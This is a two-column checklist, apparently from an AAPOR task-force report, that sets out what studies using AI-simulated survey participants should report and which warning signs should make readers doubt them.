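*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research's task force on AI, assesses AI tools in terms of total survey error, a framework for all the ways a survey can go wrong. The list below covers only simulated participants. The left column is for someone writing up a study, and the right column is for someone deciding whether to believe it.

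| What to report | What should worry a reader |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the simulation, and the exact result it has to get right: an average, a ranking, a treatment effect or individual answers | The study validates one kind of result and uses another |
| The model version, dates, settings, complete prompts and raw replies | The report names only a product, such as "ChatGPT" |
| Every configuration tried, with its result, and the rule for choosing among them | A single configuration appears without a reason |
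| Results for the blank condition, the role instruction alone and an irrelevant persona | The study credits the persona without having run the model without it |
| The spread across wordings, option orders and repeated runs | The error margin reflects only the number of simulated participants |
| The share of refusals and invalid answers, by question and group | The number of participants changes between analyses |
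| Who the human participants were, when they answered, and how well two halves of them agree | The benchmark is a small sample or a single famous experiment |
| The score of simple baselines, such as the item mean or a statistical model fitted to the human data | An accuracy figure stands alone |
| Errors for each group and the spread of answers, as well as the overall average | Only the headline figures match |
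| Performance on people, and if necessary questions, that played no part in choosing the configuration | The researchers adjusted the prompts on the same data that they report |
| A check for recall, and at least one new or altered task | All the tasks are older than the model |
| For any claim about people, a human sample and the estimate with and without the simulated data | A significant p-value comes from simulated participants alone |
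| Who paid for the study, and what they sell | A vendor is the only source for the accuracy of its own product |
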